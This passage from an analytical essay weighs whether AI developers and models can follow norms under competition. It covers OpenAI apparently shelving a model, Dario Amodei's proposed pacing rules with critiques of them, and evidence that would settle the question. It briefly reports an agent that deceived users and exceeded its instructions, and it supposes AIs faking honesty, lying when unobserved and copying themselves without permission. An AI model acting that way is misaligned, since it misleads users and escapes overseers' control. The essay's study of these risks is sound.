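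In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI had gone without its planned upgrade for several weeks and was still close to the lead. In Kokotajlo's terms, it mainly sacrificed date competitiveness, and it could withstand the delay.

The case doesn't show that OpenAI gave up profit for a norm. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about profit might have shelved it too. Nobody knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. A stricter test would be whether a company shelves a model that customers love and that harms only other people.

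### Making every rival pay

A developer can accept a delay more easily if its rivals face the same one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined laws that would require leading AI companies to assess risks and allow outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

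A company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not could lose a race like the one in Kokotajlo's first scenario. If every company waits, their order stays the same. Like the fine for selling fake smoke alarms, the proposal would therefore remove the advantage of whoever is least careful.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because fixed costs are harder on small companies. If the required assessments cost $5 million a year, they would take 10% of revenue at a company that earns $50 million a year and 0.05% at one that earns $10 billion. Rules that covered only the largest developers would avoid much of this problem. A rule can both reduce a real danger and protect established companies,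 so Amodei's interest in the plan doesn't show that it is wrong.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require limits on competition, at least against locusts, but he fears that the power to impose those limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation. A national law also wouldn't bind developers abroad.

### What would count against each side?

Several possible findings would count against the claim that winners must be relentless optimizers:

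- A model that follows a strict honesty instruction earns about as much as the same model without it, even in markets where nobody punishes lies.
- Buyers pay more for AIs that outsiders have checked for honesty, and keep doing so for years.
- Developers that hold back unsafe models keep their customers.

Other findings would count against the view that norm-bound AIs can keep up:

- The cost of honesty rises as agents become more skilled and run out of honest ways to increase profit.
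- AIs learn to fake honesty so well that buyers stop paying extra for it.
- A developer loses its position after a safety delay, and its rivals respond by dropping their own tests.
- AIs begin to copy themselves without permission, and the most aggressive ones spread fastest.

GPT-6 Astra's success on Vending-Bench doesn't show whether the model follows norms or is a maximizer that found honesty profitable. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to observe how a model behaves when lying would be more profitable and it believes nobody will find out.
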